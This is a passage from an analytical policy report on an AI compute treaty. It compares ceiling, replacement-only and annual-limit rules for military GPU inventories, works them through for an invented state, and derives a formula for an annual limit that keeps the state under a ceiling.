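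Replacing chips one for one would leave some evidence outside the building. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site allows for 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so 100,000 of them would need about 250 megawatts, compared with about 100 megawatts for the same number of H100s. Satellite images might show the new cooling equipment and substations. An army that couldn't expand its power supply could run only about 40,000 of the new chips, but if each is rated at four H100s, it would still have 60% more computing power than before.

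### Three rules for the same state

To limit the excluded inventory, the parties could cap its computing power, allow new chips in only as replacements for chips that the state has returned or destroyed, or restrict how much may enter each year. The table applies each rule to the invented state, with the same 50,000 in returns and witnessed destruction and the same possible undeclared inflow.

| Rule | Declared transfers over five years | Book inventory | Upper bound |
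|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 450,000 | 250,000 | 400,000 | 550,000 |
| Replacement only | 50,000 | 200,000 | 350,000 |
| Annual limit of 30,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 |

A ceiling limits what rivals care about most and lets the state decide when to expand, but inspectors can't apply it without a good estimate of the opening stock.

Replacement, like nuclear substitution, avoids this problem, but an army that expects to expand would resist it. The exchange has to be measured in computing power, so that an army returning 100,000 H100s could take 25,000 chips each rated at four H100s. If the rule counted chips instead, the army could take 100,000 of the more powerful chips.

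The parties would also have to decide how much replacement computing power to allow for each broken chip. With no replacement, the military's working stock would shrink every year as chips failed. With full replacement, a military with 50,000 broken H100s could exchange them for working chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s. Its usable computing power would rise, but not above the total already recorded in the account. Full replacement seems the better choice because it gives the state a reason to bring broken chips out for destruction.

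An annual limit is the easiest rule to check. Inspectors add up the declared transfers for the year and compare the total with the limit. By itself, the limit only slows growth. At 50,000 a year, the upper bound for the invented state would reach the same 550,000 and keep rising. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar provision further up the supply chain. It would let the treaty's executive council cap yearly chip production at a level that allows for replacing old chips and modest expansion, but not for stockpiling.

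The parties could choose an annual limit that also keeps the state under a ceiling:

annual limit = (ceiling − highest opening stock + witnessed removals − undeclared inflow) ÷ years

For the invented state, this gives (450,000 − 300,000 + 50,000 − 50,000) ÷ 5, or 30,000 a year. Inspectors could then verify compliance for all five years without learning anything more about the opening stock. The removals would have to come first, or at least keep pace with the transfers, because otherwise a state could take its full allowance and never destroy the old chips.

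There would probably be pressure to raise the limit as the industry grew. If chip sales kept rising 2.5-fold a year, a fixed limit of 30,000 H100-equivalents would be about one fortieth as large a share of the market in the fifth year as in the first. The parties should also avoid letting unused allowances accumulate. A state that saved five years' allowances could lawfully move 150,000 H100-equivalents into its bases in a single week, perhaps during a crisis.

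An honest state would get a smaller allowance because its opening stock is uncertain. It would end with only 300,000 on its books, 150,000 below the ceiling. If it let inspectors count its chips once and they confirmed the declared 200,000, the same formula would allow 50,000 a year, an extra 100,000 H100-equivalents over five years.
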